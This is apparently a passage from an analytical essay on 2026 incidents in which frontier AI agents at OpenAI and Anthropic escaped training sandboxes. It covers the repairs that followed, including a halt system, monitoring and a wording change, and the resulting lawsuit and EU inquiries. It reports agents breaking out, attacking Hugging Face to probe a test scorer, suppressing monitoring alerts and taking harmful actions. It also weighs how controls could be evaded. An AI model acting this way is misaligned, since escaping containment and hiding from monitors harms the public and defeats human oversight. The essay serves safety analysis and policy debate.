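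OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the system the company had built by November. As part of it, the company's strongest models continually try to break out of the training environment. Staff must complete a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before its release. A central system called Control Room can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Raj explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026) that Control Room also blocks all output if it breaks down, and that any job involving agents needs an approved safety case, an argument with evidence that the work is safe enough.

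Anthropic paused its own hacking tests and some of its training, then set new rules for itself and its outside testers. The table shows which repairs mainly strengthen one layer and which address a cause shared by several layers.

| Repair | Layer it strengthens | Shared cause it removes |
|---|---|---|
| No live internet in frontier training (OpenAI) | Isolation | Most of the connected services that could give many agents a way out |
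| Monitoring of frontier training and tests (both) | Detection | The habit of leaving out monitors when filters are off |
| Control Room (OpenAI) | Response | Reliance on each job's own code to stop it |
| Continual escape attempts by the company's own models (OpenAI) | Isolation | None directly, though they may reveal one |
| Safety cases and staged reviews (OpenAI) | Decisions | Untested assumptions, if reviewers challenge them |
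| Telling models what they must not do, instead of what they cannot do (Anthropic) | Restraint | The false assurance |
| Checking that every exercise has a solution (Anthropic) | Restraint | Impossible tasks, which push models to look outside the exercise |

Of these repairs, changing the wording from "You have no internet access" to "Do not access the internet" may bring the most benefit for the effort. The original statement becomes false if the isolation fails and may then mislead the model, while the instruction still applies. The change takes almost no effort, but it works only on a model that follows instructions.

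Control Room's 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitoring system decides to stop a job, so it solves a narrower problem than its speed suggests. In September, most of the delay came after a person had seen the alert. Many jobs also now depend on one central switch, and an agent that gained control of it might keep them running. The ban on live internet access covers only training. Models gain wider access once employees start using them, and OpenAI then has to depend more on monitoring and on the models' behaviour.

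Outsiders have confirmed only some of this. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI reported fixing every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

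### How much companies can learn from failure

Supporters of the 80/20 approach can find much to encourage them in these incidents. The known harm was small compared with what the models might have done. OpenAI published what happened, and two days after its first disclosure, Anthropic began the search that uncovered incidents involving Anthropic's own models. In July, OpenAI took eleven days after agents regained internet access to detect activity that led it to discover the Hugging Face attack. In September, it detected an escape within 15 minutes. Anthropic's newer models also did better in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, taking a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. A company that had waited for a perfect sandbox might not have discovered which of its assumptions were wrong.

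A less comforting explanation is that the agents did limited harm because they were only trying to get a test score. Their attack on Hugging Face faded partly because it revealed nothing useful about the scorer and partly because many of their runs had ended. Luck also played a part, since Anthropic's research model stopped when it recognised a real target but carried on in most reruns. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the OpenAI incident, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

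Trial and error also works only if someone notices the errors. These agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and OpenAI found little sign that they were trying to deceive human reviewers. A more capable model with a reason to hide its actions might leave no such record. If it copied itself to computers outside the company, rebuilding a server would not undo the mistake.

Companies can therefore learn from each failure, but each also carries some risk of irreversible harm. California says OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 failures had a 0.1% chance of causing irreversible harm, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 8%. At 1% each, it would be about 55%. Nobody knows the real probability, but it presumably rises as models become more capable. Learning from failure was probably worth the risk with the models of 2026,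 but it could become reckless within a few generations, even if companies keep learning at the same speed.

METR wants independent investigators to establish which training caused an incident and whether the planned repairs would deal with it. But The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and companies may release several new models in that time. Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. It has some evidence that changes in training reduced the problem, but it also says that the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. The test environment was simulated, so the results may not show what the models would do to a real target.

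Judging by replays of July's events, OpenAI's expanded monitoring would have raised an alert more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying that incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the monitoring would detect a new kind of escape. September was a fairer test, in which the monitoring succeeded but the response was slow.

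### Lawsuits and inquiries

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI could reply that the agents used software flaws that nobody had known about. That is a fair defence for missing any one flaw, but a weaker one for restarting the tests after agents had already escaped through the same service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own report documents several missed warnings.

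The state sued under general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance because its disclosure law mainly covers published frameworks and incident reports. It wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe only $200,000, so a court order would matter far more. No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI says the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI company has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

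The suit could make it harder to learn from future failures. California relies partly on OpenAI's own reports, including its admission in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Lawyers at other companies may now advise publishing less. But without the threat of penalties, a company has less reason to prevent failures. The compulsory incident reports that Casper and colleagues recommend would ease this conflict.

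In October The Next Web relayed a Euronews report that the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as early as that month. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act does not apply, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but these companies never intended to test their models on real targets. The exemption fits OpenAI's unreleased research model better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells. If the lawyers are right, a company would have fewer duties under the Act while testing an unreleased model without filters than after adding the filters and putting the model on sale.
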